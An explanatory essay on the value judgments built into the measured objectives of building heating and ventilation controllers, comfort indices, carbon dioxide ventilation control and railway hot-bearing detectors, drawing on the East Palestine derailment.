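# Value judgments hidden in the instrumented objectives of AI control systems

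## How a control system gets its objective from instruments

A control system is equipment or software that uses measurements to run a physical plant, such as the heating in a building, the generators on a power grid or the pumps in a factory. Many control systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. Others plan with a mathematical model or learn from data, and people tend to call these AI. For both kinds, somebody has to supply a goal that a computer can evaluate. The managers of an office may want people to work in comfort at reasonable cost, but no instrument measures comfort or reasonableness, so engineers define a substitute goal using temperatures, flows, prices and records.

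The operator's goal is what the people responsible for a plant want from it, whether or not anyone measures it. An instrumented objective replaces this with a goal whose terms a computer calculates from sensor readings and recorded data. It relies on proxies, which are measured quantities that stand in for important things nobody measures directly. Building an instrumented objective requires value judgments, which are decisions about which outcomes or whose losses matter more that the physical facts alone do not settle. Philosophers dispute whether engineers could leave such decisions to others, but even in an ordinary office, someone has made them before the heating comes on.

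### From purpose to valve

For example, an office floor might have one thermostat on an inner wall, a row of desks along the windows, and one valve that sets how much hot water reaches its radiators. The purpose, as above, is to let people work in comfort at reasonable cost.

An engineer first has to pick a quantity, and usually picks air temperature, which is cheap to measure, but comfort depends on more than temperature. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of control for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), cites a survey of two Norwegian buildings. Poor air quality and lack of natural light each scored 9 out of 10 as influences on comfort, while uncomfortable temperature scored 8. Using a carbon dioxide sensor to control the fans would help people in a crowded meeting room more than any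 thermostat would.

The engineer also has to choose where to put the thermostat. Fitting only one already treats the floor as a single zone. *Thermal Zoning For HVAC Design* quotes the trade's definition of a zone, which includes spaces with needs so similar that "a single controlling device" can keep conditions right throughout. Real floors often don't meet that definition. Li, Yoon and colleagues observe that spaces sharing a thermostat differ in orientation, window size and occupancy. According to *Do Spatially Distributed Sensor Measurements Provide Better Representation of Indoor Environment* (2023), installers often put office sensors where it is practical rather than where people work, which leads to complaints. The same case study recommends at least two temperature sensors for the offices it examined, which ranged from 20 to 210 m². It found that controlling from a sensor near the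 outer wall can raise heating energy by 0.4% to 40%, depending on climate and building type. Moving our thermostat to the windows would therefore help the people who sit there at the expense of whoever pays for heat, and nobody can tell whether the added cost is trivial or large without studying the particular building.

The controller rarely works from raw readings. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hotels that takes readings every five minutes. Before its forecasting model learns from them, the software clips temperatures to a plausible range and fills gaps in a sensor's data using that unit's own pattern at the same time of day over roughly the last three days. These steps are sensible protections against bad data, but they also mean that a room whose sensor has failed is treated as if it were having an ordinary day. Averaging the readings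 matters more. Suppose our floor gets eight sensors, of which seven read 22 °C and the one by the coldest window reads 18 °C. The average is 21.5 °C, so the controller does little. If the engineer gives the controller the lowest reading instead, the desk by the window warms up, but the other seven areas may get too hot.

Next, the engineer sets a permitted band. A setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold. A threshold is the level at which a reading or an estimated probability triggers an alarm or an action. A badly placed threshold causes false alarms or missed ones. Philosophers discuss the general problem as inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Heating systems often have two temperatures between which neither heating nor cooling runs. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a representative schedule for an occupied building, with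 a heating setpoint of 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 60 °F (about 15.6 °C) otherwise. This saves energy without making office workers uncomfortable, but cleaners who start at 10:30 p.m. work in the cold and would benefit from a later changeover.

Now the band has to meet the budget. A weight is the number that fixes how much of one term in an objective is worth a unit of another. A constraint is a limit that the controller must respect and may not trade against other terms. In the design of Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, upper and lower temperature limits are constraints on one "representative" indoor measurement, and inside those limits the controller minimises the total of heat supplied times an effective price. For heating, that price can take this form:

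effective price = (energy price + pollution price × emissions per kWh of energy) ÷ equipment efficiency

If the pollution price is zero, the calculation leaves out the people outside the building who bear the emissions. Raising the price helps them, but it either costs the tenant money or leaves conditions on the floor closer to the edge of their allowed range.

Ali and colleagues instead trade comfort against energy directly. Except for the small fan-coil units, their configuration weights comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6. The comfort penalty starts when the temperature is more than half a degree from target and reaches its maximum at two degrees, so a room four degrees off incurs the same penalty as a room two degrees off. A penalty that kept growing beyond two degrees would favour the people in the worst rooms.

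The controller's final output is a command, such as opening the valve to 60%. Designers also choose how fast that command can change. The hotel system limits each change to ten percentage points per five-minute step, so a chilled-water valve needs at least fifty minutes to go from shut to fully open. The limit guards against erratic commands but makes a guest in a hot room wait longer for cooling. On our office floor, having only one valve matters more than how fast it moves, because it serves every desk in the same way. Separate valves for the window side would let the engineer warm the cold desks without overheating the others, but would require more pipework and sensors.

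### How a controller picks its command

The oldest method is feedback control. The controller takes a reading, compares it with the setpoint, acts to shrink the difference, and repeats. A household thermostat does this by switching the heating on and off. Industry mostly uses a refined version, the PID controller, which responds to how large the difference is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

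Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to plan ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and then plans again with fresh readings. Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, in *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, compare it to satellite navigation, with weather and energy prices in place of traffic. On our floor, it might warm the rooms before dawn, while electricity is cheap, and then heat them less during the morning peak.

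Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error in simulation, on recorded data or on the real plant. At each step the controller receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the controller to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward "encodes user-specified goals" (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*), as the cost function does in model predictive control.

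The method does, however, affect how firm a limit is. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that most forms of reinforcement learning do not readily accommodate constraints, so researchers usually add a penalty for breaking a limit. The controller can then break a temperature limit if the energy saving outweighs the penalty. Model predictive control can hold a firm limit, but researchers often soften the limits on indoor temperature so that the optimiser still finds an answer on days when no plan would satisfy every limit. Most of the studies in the review kept the limits on equipment firm. These choices have a technical reason, but they allow the controller to sacrifice occupants' comfort for other goals while keeping the compressor within its capacity.

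### Faulty sensors, wrong quantities and contested ones

Suppose the people by the windows complain of cold while the thermostat shows 22 °C. The thermostat may be faulty. If the air around it is at 19 °C, a technician can prove the error with a second thermometer and replace the part.

The thermostat may also be accurate but measure the wrong quantity. The air is at 22 °C at the inner wall, where the thermostat measures it, but at 19 °C by the windows, and the managers want the desks there to be comfortable too. Recalibrating won't help, so the engineer has to move the sensor, add another or measure something else.

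The complaint may also concern a contested quantity. Suppose the managers put an accurate sensor on every desk and steer the heating by the share of staff whose desks are within the band. Everyone agrees that the figure is 90%, but the window staff object that the same 10% are cold every day. Better sensors cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whose discomfort should count and for how much. A manager who mistakes the complaint for a sensor fault will send a technician, who will find nothing wrong, and the complaint will look unfounded.

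A technical fault and a contested choice can be hard to tell apart. Pritoni and colleagues tested model predictive control in a 60,000-square-foot office and cut energy use and cost by roughly 50 to 60% in summer. The savings came from reducing simultaneous heating and cooling. They attribute this overlap to "excessive" reheating, which means warming air that the plant has just cooled, to keep a minority of the offices comfortable. They also report steadier temperatures than under the old controller, which is evidence against a large loss of comfort. But how much reheating is excessive depends partly on how much energy the comfort of a few offices is worth, which an energy meter cannot measure.

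Even a well-chosen proxy can fail once someone uses it as an objective. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Theorems and experiments have since examined when this adage holds. On the office floor, the temperature at the wall and the comfort at the desks rise and fall together as long as the radiators do the heating. If someone puts a fan heater under the thermostat, the system can meet its objective while the staff are cold. Ali and colleagues met the same problem when designing their reward. A bonus for using less energy than a target would reward the controller for keeping the valve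 shut "while comfort collapses", so they set the bonus to zero.

### Learned controllers at the end of 2026

Learned and predictive controllers are still uncommon in buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 2,892 papers on model predictive control and reinforcement learning for HVAC and found that only 4% reported field demonstrations, and that industry had not widely adopted either method. They judged that 71% of the demonstrations used protocols that may give unreliable estimates of performance. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, so the methods can save money despite their slow adoption. Writing in 2026, Pritoni and colleagues still report limited market adoption of model predictive control, which can take specialists weeks or months to design for a single building, and little field validation of reinforcement learning.

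Some of these systems already work in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial cooling systems with the building-management provider Trane Technologies, with savings of 9% and 13% against Trane's own rule-of-thumb controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports a controller trained entirely on a simulated copy of a home and then run in the real, occupied one, where it kept temperatures within the desired ranges. The reinforcement-learning part of Ali and colleagues' hotel system issues advice for 104 units but has never controlled a valve directly.

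Human operators watch transmission grids from control centres and intervene when necessary (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Much of the research surveyed in that paper grew out of simulated competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when sensor data suggest that it will soon fail. In the wider field of facility upkeep, Honeywell's recent product Forge Cognition uses AI agents to help staff run buildings and keep equipment reliable. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports a pilot at a campus of the chip company NVIDIA.

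Several of the best-documented cases in which a measured objective diverged from the operators' goal involve ordinary automatic control, with no learning. They are relevant to AI because engineers build objectives for both kinds of system in the same way, from chosen quantities, sensors, thresholds and weights. The two kinds of system also share hardware. In about three quarters of the field tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, the advanced controller only adjusted setpoints, and conventional control loops did the rest. Grid operators steer generators without a learning algorithm, using the area control error, a running measure of the imbalance between supply and demand in their area.

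A single number in such a conventional system can reflect a value judgment. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, publishes Guideline 36, a voluntary set of standard rules for HVAC control. *Energy Saving Estimation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Supervisory Setpoint Reset Controls* describes the guideline's sequences as ones that "prioritize energy efficiency". Under one of the rules, the controller lowers the air pressure in the ducts step by step to save fan energy, and raises it when enough zones request more. A designer can set how many requests the controller ignores before it responds. In an addendum, ASHRAE (2024) explains that ignoring fewer requests makes the system more responsive and ignoring more saves energy. The old default was two, which designers "seldom changed in practice". The new default is 10% of the zones, so a system with 100 zones now ignores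 ten requests instead of two, and a system with ten zones ignores only one. For critical zones, ASHRAE directs designers to set the number to zero. A second ASHRAE addendum from 2024 extends "importance multipliers" to every kind of request, which lets a designer make one room's request count for more than another's.

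## Choosing what to measure: comfort and air quality in buildings

The engineer on the office floor picked air temperature because it is cheap to measure. In 1970, the Danish engineer Ole Fanger published a fuller measure of comfort, a formula that uses a description of a room and its occupants to predict how warm they will feel. Building standards rely on it, but many buildings cannot supply the readings a controller needs to use it.

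### Fanger's index

Fanger's formula gives the predicted mean vote (PMV), the average rating a group of people would give if asked how warm they felt. The scale has seven points: −3 (cold), −2 (cool), −1 (slightly cool), 0 (neutral), +1 (slightly warm), +2 (warm) and +3 (hot). Four of the six inputs describe the room: air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two describe the people: their metabolic rate, which is the heat their bodies produce, and the insulation of their clothing. Roughly, the formula compares the heat a body produces with the heat it can comfortably lose to the room, and converts the difference into a vote. The climate-chamber experiments behind the formula had 1,396 subjects, mainly of college age, according to *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019).

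A second formula turns the vote into the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

Even in a neutral room, with a vote of 0, this gives 5% of people unhappy. The share rises to about 10% at ±0.5, about 26% at ±1 and about 77% at ±2. Fanger's experiments showed that no office climate would satisfy everyone, according to The Conversation's *Why is it so cold in here*.

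The predicted percentage depends on what counts as dissatisfaction. In the model, people count as dissatisfied only if they vote +2 or higher, or −2 or lower, so somebody who is slightly cool all winter counts as satisfied. The curve is also symmetrical, so being too cold counts the same as being too hot.

ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the fourth edition of the international standard ISO 7730, explains how to calculate the predicted mean vote (PMV) and the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) and use them to assess a room. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), a catalogue entry for the same standard, gives its scope as "healthy men and women", so it may not suit the residents of a care home. ASHRAE's Standard 55 also uses the PMV, but ASHRAE dropped the PPD from the 2017 edition because field studies had found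 it only weakly related to the dissatisfaction people reported.

The standards also let the operator decide how strict to be. REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, lists the office temperatures in the European standard EN 15251. The strictest category runs from 21 to 23 °C in the heating season and from 23.5 to 25.5 °C in the cooling season. The next allows 20 to 24 °C and 23 to 26 °C, and the third 19 to 25 °C and 22 to 27 °C. A landlord who moves to a looser category saves energy but makes the building less comfortable for the tenants who feel heat or cold most.

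Adaptive comfort sets the target from the weather instead. People dress for the season, open windows and expect to be warmer in summer, so the temperature they find neutral follows the temperature outdoors. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the usual formula:

neutral temperature = 17.8 + 0.31 × recent average outdoor temperature (°C)

The target indoor temperature rises with the outdoor average, from 20.9 °C when the average is 10 °C to about 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C. Thermostats that combine this method with occupancy sensing reportedly cut energy use by 30 to 50%. Standards mostly recommend the method for naturally ventilated buildings. It assumes people are free to adapt, so it works less well for a receptionist in uniform behind a sealed window than for someone who can change clothes and open the window.

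### Whose body and whose clothes

The most public argument about the index is about the metabolic rate. In 2015 Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt, of Maastricht University, argued in *Nature Climate Change* that the standards had based this rate on an average man. Scientific American's *Your Thermostat May Be Sexist* describes him as 40 years old, weighing 155 pounds (70 kg) and giving off 58 watts per square metre of body surface. Architect's *Reframing the Battle of the Thermostats* reports that the researchers measured 16 women doing light office work in a climate-controlled room and found lower rates.

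Accounts differ on how far women's metabolic rate falls below the standard male value of 58 watts per square metre. REHVA quotes the paper as saying that the standard value may overestimate women's rate "by up to 35 percent", which would put the lowest true figure near 43. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* puts women's rate 20 to 35% below men's, which would make the lowest figure about 38. Either way, a person who produces less heat needs a warmer room, so an index that uses the male value would rate a room as neutral when many women find it cold. The two researchers proposed modelling the body to find the conditions in which it can hold its core temperature without shivering or sweating. Engineers could run the model separately for men and women, or for lighter and heavier people.

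Defenders of the standards replied within days. In Building Design+Construction's *Difference in male-female thermal comfort is due to clothing, ASHRAE says*, Bjarne Olesen, an ASHRAE board member and former chair of the Standard 55 committee, said that the basic research had used more than 1,000 subjects, with equal numbers of women and men. REHVA reports that in the main experiments, 488 men and 488 women sat still in the same light clothing. The men preferred 25.4 °C on average and the women 25.8 °C. In a smaller experiment with 32 of each, the figures were 25.0 °C and 25.1 °C. REHVA explains that women's skin is slightly cooler and loses less heat by evaporation, which balances their lower metabolism. It also objects that Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt measured no men for comparison.

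Women wearing the same clothes as men didn't want a much warmer room, as they should have if their lower metabolic rate had the effect that the critics claim. This is a good answer to the charge that the standards rest on men alone, but people in offices don't wear identical clothes. REHVA accepts that women are more often dissatisfied than men in the same conditions, citing a meta-analysis that found a ratio of 1.74. It attributes the summer difference mostly to clothing, because women dress for the season while men keep their suits on. REHVA says that if a building followed the standard with summer clothing as the input, the women would be satisfied but the men might not be.

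The argument about metabolism leads to clothing, another of the six inputs. Whoever enters the clothing value decides whether the room is neutral for the person in a jacket or the person in a summer dress. ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort Mythologies* denies that Standard 55 favours men and names clothing choices and dress codes as the main source of the difference between men and women. Dress codes can change. In 2005, Japan's government set thermostats in its buildings to 82 °F (about 28 °C) from June to October and let staff take off their jackets. The environment ministry estimated that the programme saved 460,000 tons of carbon dioxide in its first year, according to Scientific American.

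Separately, many American offices are colder than the standards recommend. *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort* (Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 US office buildings and found that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, while the standards set a limit of 20%. Women made up nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied, and their odds of dissatisfaction were about 1.8 times as high as men's. Men made only 24% of the complaints about cold in summer. Of the women, 42% said the temperature interfered with their work, while 44% of the men said it helped them.

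The survey's sample has weaknesses because respondents chose to take part and 45% of the surveys came from California, so Parkinson and colleagues also collected 16,791 tweets about cold offices. Women wrote 66% of the tweets for which the team could infer the writer's sex from a username, although women made up an estimated 55% of American Twitter users. Complaints rose in summer among women but not among men. Neither dataset includes thermostat settings, so the team could not establish the cause, but they suspect low setpoints and badly configured equipment. REHVA also thinks that summer settings are often too low, citing a study of 100 office buildings that averaged 22.9 °C in summer and 23.4 °C in winter.

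A controller that holds 22 °C all summer meets its objective even if occupants are uncomfortable, and its temperature log would not show their complaints. Asking occupants to choose the setpoint may not fix this. *Thermostat wars*, a study of households, found that women were uncomfortable more often than men, and that men were more likely to report that negotiations over the thermostat had ended in agreement or compromise. A learning controller that treats the final setting as what the household wants may learn the preference of whoever usually wins these negotiations.

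### Testing the index against people's votes

Even if everyone agreed on the values for metabolism and clothing, the index might not work. Cheung and colleagues compared its predictions with 56,771 votes in the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which gathers more than 50 field studies from around the world. When they sorted predictions and votes into the seven categories, the PMV matched the vote 34% of the time and missed by about one point on average. In homes it matched only 25% of the time. Its predictions of "cold" were correct 7% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess among seven categories.

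People mostly felt closer to neutral than the formula predicted. In rooms with a cold or cool PMV, close to 75% of the votes on acceptability were favourable. A quarter of the votes were unfavourable in rooms with a neutral PMV, even though the PPD there would be about 5%. An operator who follows the index will therefore waste energy by keeping the building within a narrower range than most people need, and will still get many complaints.

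Fanger designed PMV to predict a group's average vote, so individual votes are a harsh test. But Cheung and colleagues also checked averages, and found that the mean vote moved by only 0.41 points for each point of PMV. A better defence of PMV is that field researchers often had to estimate clothing and activity, and nobody knows how much of the error comes from those estimates. But if trained researchers can't supply good inputs, a building manager probably can't either. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* reports somewhat better results from 41,977 Chinese records, with 41.2% correct in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

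Cheung and colleagues also tried predicting votes from air temperature alone. With category boundaries set by engineering judgement, they predicted 35% of votes correctly. Using software to tune the boundaries on the same database raised this to 43%, with the "neutral" category stretching from 18 to 30 °C. But about 42% of all votes were neutral, so guessing "neutral" every time would have done almost as well. Air temperature is a poor predictor of how an individual feels, but in ordinary buildings, Fanger's other five inputs, as people actually measure or guess them, don't seem to improve the predictions.

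### The temperature band in learned controllers

This gives the designers of learned controllers a defensible reason to use air temperature. They also have a practical reason, because the sensors for the other comfort factors are missing.

Designers can substitute plausible values for the readings of missing sensors. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (Brusey, Hintea and colleagues, 2017) measures comfort in a simulated car by equivalent temperature, which is simpler than the PMV. It estimates the air speed around the passenger as a tenth of the flow from the vents and assumes that surrounding surfaces are as warm as the cabin's interior. It also fixes clothing insulation at 0.7 clo, which corresponds to long trousers and a short-sleeved shirt. The controller would therefore calculate that a driver in a winter coat was comfortable when the driver was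 too hot.

The other way is to leave the missing inputs out. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained controllers on a simulation of eight small houses in Morocco, each treated as one zone. The comfort penalty for a zone is zero between 20 and 26 °C and grows by one unit for each degree outside that band. The reward combines the sum of these penalties with a penalty for energy use. Ziadi and colleagues explain that richer measures such as the PMV need "additional sensor inputs not available in the current testbed", and call their penalty "a standard choice" for reinforcement learning in buildings. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues and the supervisory design of Dierking and colleagues also measure comfort by temperature alone, though nobody seems to have counted how many controllers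 do.

A comfort penalty can leave out even data that the controller receives. The Moroccan controllers received the humidity and the number of occupants in every zone as inputs, but neither affects the penalty. A degree outside the band adds the same penalty in Zone 6, which has eight people in 16 m², as in Zone 3, which has three people in 52 m². Zone 6 holds 23% of the occupants but supplies only one of the eight terms in the sum. One of the trained controllers used 27.6% less energy than a rule-based controller, but over the year Zone 6 accumulated 10,713 degree-hours outside the band, against a median of 4,513 across the zones. Ziadi and colleagues attribute this to crowding, which heats the room quickly. Multiplying each zone's penalty by the number of people in it would give Zone 6 more protection, but would probably use more energy or give the emptier houses less protection. A second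 controller, trained with a different algorithm, cut the median to 615 degree-hours but saved only 2.4% of the energy.

The band also affects who is comfortable when every zone is inside it. Because the penalty there is zero, the controller can save energy by letting rooms drift towards 20 °C in winter and 26 °C in summer. How far they drift depends partly on the weight given to comfort against energy. In winter, the drift benefits whoever pays for heat and suits people who are warmly dressed or moving about, but makes people who sit still in light clothing less comfortable. In summer, it would be a relief to many of the women in Parkinson and colleagues' survey, but a nuisance to a man who has to wear a suit.

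The single year-round band of 20 to 26 °C combines the winter and summer ranges of EN 15251's second category, so it also counts 21 °C in August as comfortable, although the summer range starts at 23 °C. Ziadi and colleagues don't let their controllers set cooling below 23 °C, which largely avoids the problem. In an office without that limit, such overcooling would use more energy but incur no comfort penalty.

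Leaving out the missing inputs harms people near hot or cold surfaces most. ASHRAE says the thermostat value is "NOT a proxy for thermal comfort", and The Conversation reports that radiant heat matters more than air temperature in the gentle air of an office. In still air, the formula that Brusey and colleagues use for equivalent temperature is the average of the air and radiant temperatures. For someone in air at 21 °C surrounded by surfaces averaging 15 °C, the equivalent temperature is 18 °C. That is two degrees below the band, but the controller would record no discomfort because the air temperature is within it. This is compatible with the finding that air temperature predicts votes about as well as the PMV. Most people don't sit beside a cold window, so a measure that fails the few who do can still perform tolerably well across a large database.

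Ziadi and colleagues certify one of their controllers as safe, by which they mean that every zone stays between 20 and 26 °C. In the simulated year, the same controller had at least one zone outside that range 15.4% of the time. The certificate covers only air temperature, so a zone at 25 °C meets the definition even if the air is humid enough to make people sweat.

### Carbon dioxide as a stand-in for air quality

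People breathe out carbon dioxide, so it builds up when a room has many occupants and little outdoor air. Once the level has settled, a simple relation holds:

indoor CO₂ − outdoor CO₂ = CO₂ produced per person ÷ outdoor air supplied per person

If each person gets half as much outdoor air, the difference between indoor and outdoor carbon dioxide levels doubles. A carbon dioxide sensor therefore tracks ventilation per person, but its reading also depends on who is in the room, because people produce carbon dioxide at rates that vary with age, sex, body mass and activity. Small children produce less than adults, so a controller that holds a classroom to a carbon dioxide limit calculated for adults will give each child less air than it would give an adult.

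The limit of 1,000 parts per million (ppm) for indoor carbon dioxide comes from concern about smell. In the nineteenth century Max von Pettenkofer proposed it as a marker of stale air, and argued that the harm came from other substances that people give off. Later researchers set ventilation rates by finding how much outdoor air made body odour acceptable. According to ASHRAE's *Position Document on Indoor Carbon Dioxide* (2025), 1,000 ppm corresponds to about 8 litres of outdoor air per second per person. ASHRAE included the limit in its 1989 ventilation standard but later removed it because people kept misinterpreting it. The current standard's ventilation rates imply about 1,000 ppm in offices, but more than 2,500 ppm in conference rooms and auditoriums.

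ASHRAE holds that carbon dioxide is not an overall indicator of air quality, though measuring it can be useful to people who understand its limits. The gas itself may do some harm. Six studies linked levels around 1,000 ppm to poorer mental performance, but others found no effect, and ASHRAE does not consider the evidence strong enough to change its standards. The larger problem is that the reading misses pollutants that don't depend on how many people are in the room, such as mould, formaldehyde from furniture, and smoke from outside. It also misses the benefit of filters and ultraviolet lamps, which can remove particles or inactivate viruses without changing the carbon dioxide level.

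These gaps matter more when the reading controls the fans. Demand-controlled ventilation adjusts the supply of outdoor air to the number of people present, often using a carbon dioxide sensor. It avoids heating or cooling air for empty rooms, and some energy standards require it. ASHRAE now publishes carbon dioxide setpoints for this purpose but warns against using them as indicators of air quality.

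Suppose a meeting room with new carpet holds ten people and receives 80 litres of outdoor air per second, or 8 per person. When eight people leave, the carbon dioxide reading falls, and the controller closes the dampers until the level returns to its setpoint, at about 16 litres per second. The two who stay still get 8 litres each, but the carpet gives off as much formaldehyde as before. With a fifth of the outdoor air, the formaldehyde concentration will eventually rise about fivefold. If the designer had set a minimum flow of 40 litres per second, it would only double. ASHRAE leaves such pollutants for the designer to deal with separately, so protection from them depends on whether someone considered the carpet's emissions.

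The choice is harder when one of the two remaining people is infectious. The virus in the air also rises to about five times its former concentration, ignoring filters and natural decay, and the other person's risk rises by roughly the same factor as long as it stays small. Yet the expected number of infections falls, because only one person now faces the higher risk, while nine faced the lower one. The sensor's reading doesn't determine whether the manager should protect each individual, which would mean opening the dampers, or limit total cases, which might mean accepting the energy saving.

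During the COVID-19 pandemic, several organisations recommended switching off demand-controlled ventilation or lowering its setpoints. According to ASHRAE, switching it off keeps outdoor air at the designer's planned minimum, whereas lowering the setpoint may bring in more.

A high reading can mislead as well. In a room with good filters, the carbon dioxide level may be high while the air carries few infectious particles, which is why ASHRAE advises against using carbon dioxide as a direct indicator of infection risk. A controller that responds to the high reading will use energy to bring in outdoor air that adds little protection. When there is wildfire smoke outside, it will also bring in more smoke unless the filters catch it. Some air cleaners remove only carbon dioxide. If a building manager installs one in a room with demand-controlled ventilation, the reading drops and the controller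 cuts the outdoor air, so other pollutants from people and furniture build up.

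## Choosing where sensors go: railway bearings and water networks

A carbon dioxide sensor won't detect formaldehyde no matter where it is installed, and even a sensor that measures the right quantity can miss trouble that starts somewhere else. A controller responds only to conditions that reach its sensors, so whoever places them decides whose rooms, which stretches of track and which kinds of failure can trigger a response. A derailment in Ohio shows what can happen between two sensors, and water engineers have formulated the choice of sensor sites as a mathematical problem.

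### The East Palestine derailment

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Twenty of its 149 cars were tank cars containing hazardous materials. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) traces the accident to a wheel bearing on the 23rd car. Thirty-eight cars left the track, three tank cars broke open and fed a fire, and about 2,100 residents had to leave the area for five days. Nobody died, but the railroad reported 24 minor injuries from inhaling fumes.

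Three days later, the local incident commander had five cars of vinyl chloride blown open and burned. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that investigates accidents, found this unnecessary. Its *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) attributes the decision to incomplete and misleading information from the railroad and its contractors.

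A wheel bearing lets an axle turn freely. If its inner parts start to rub, friction heats the bearing, breaks down the lubricant and can eventually make the bearing seize. The end of the axle then fails and the car loses its support. To catch this early, railroads install hot bearing detectors beside the track, which take an infrared reading of each passing bearing and compare it with the air temperature. A healthy bearing usually reads 20 to 25 °F (11 to 14 °C) above the air.

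The train passed 11 detectors in its last 120 miles or so. The first nine readings for the bearing that failed were between 21 and 44 °F above the air temperature. The last three detectors gave these results:

| Detector | Distance from previous detector | Reading above air temperature | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | not shown | 38 °F (21 °C) | None |
| Salem | 11 miles | 103 °F (57 °C) | Non-critical, to an analyst only |
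| East Palestine | 19 miles | 253 °F (141 °C) | Critical, to the crew and the analyst |

Norfolk Southern had set the critical alarm at 200 °F above the air temperature. Above that level, the system warned the crew by radio. It alerted only the railroad's monitoring desk if a bearing was 170 to 200 °F above the air temperature, if it was 115 °F hotter than the bearing at the other end of its axle, or if successive readings showed a rising trend or a sudden jump.

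At Salem, the reading was well below both fixed levels. It could not have met the 115 °F test either, unless the opposite bearing was colder than the air. The jump from 38 °F did trigger an alert to the desk, where a single analyst, working from home, monitored alerts from the railroad's whole network. The analyst was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains and did not notice it. Even if the analyst had noticed, the railroad's procedures would not have required the crew to stop and inspect the train after this kind of alert, and they set no deadline for contacting the crew.

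As the train passed the Salem detector, a security camera on a nearby building filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing. About 15 miles further on, at New Waterford, another camera filmed it glowing. Norfolk Southern did not own the cameras or have access to their footage. The railroad's next reading of the bearing came 39 minutes after the one at Salem. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal when the crew heard the critical alarm, and the bearing failed about a minute later.

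A bearing's heat starts inside, where the parts rub, and takes time to reach the outer surface, so a bearing can be on fire and still give a reading of only 103 °F above the air temperature. Funk (2024), in *Inaccurate heat detectors, weak tanker walls*, reports that NTSB investigators gave this delay as part of the reason for the inaccurate reading at Salem. The surface temperature is a proxy for the temperature inside, and the two are likely to differ most when a bearing is heating quickly.

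The Federal Railroad Administration tested the detectors, found that they worked as designed and concluded that they did not contribute to the accident. The NTSB blamed the late warning on the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the railroad's procedures and the spacing between detectors. These findings are compatible. The detectors may have measured the surface as their makers intended, just as the office thermostat correctly measured the air by its own wall.

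### Spacing, alarm levels and the law

Norfolk Southern chose the spacing and alarm levels itself. According to Progressive Railroading, the Federal Railroad Administration does not regulate where railroads install these detectors or how they operate and maintain them, unless a detector connects to the signalling system. Extra detectors cost the railroad money, but wider gaps between detectors increase the risk to people who live beside the line. The railroad was free to decide how much of that risk was worth accepting to save money.

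After the derailment, the six biggest railroads promised to space their detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop a train whenever a bearing read more than 170 °F above the air temperature. Funk doubts that either measure would have changed the outcome. The gaps on either side of Salem were 11 and 19 miles, which already averaged 15. Funk adds that Norfolk Southern already used 170 °F as its threshold. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, a reading at that level only sent a message to the desk, so the promise to stop the train was stricter than the old practice. But the Salem reading was 67 °F below the threshold.

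A promise about average spacing allows long gaps if there are short ones elsewhere. A bearing that starts to overheat at a random point between Sebring and East Palestine has a 64% chance of doing so in the 19-mile gap. A maximum spacing of 15 miles would have required another detector at or before New Waterford, where the camera filmed the glowing bearing about eight minutes before the derailment. That detector might have given the crew several more minutes to stop the train, though nobody knows what it would have read or whether they could have stopped in time.

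A critical alarm at 100 °F would have alerted the crew at Salem, though it might also stop many trains with warm but sound bearings. To choose a lower threshold well, a railroad needs to know how often sound bearings would trigger it and how surface readings relate to the temperature inside the bearing. It also has to compare the cost of a needless stop with that of a derailment, which a simple formula can do. The NTSB has called for federal rules and more research on detectors. Its investigators also want more study of detector spacing, although industry research had found 15 miles to be ideal.

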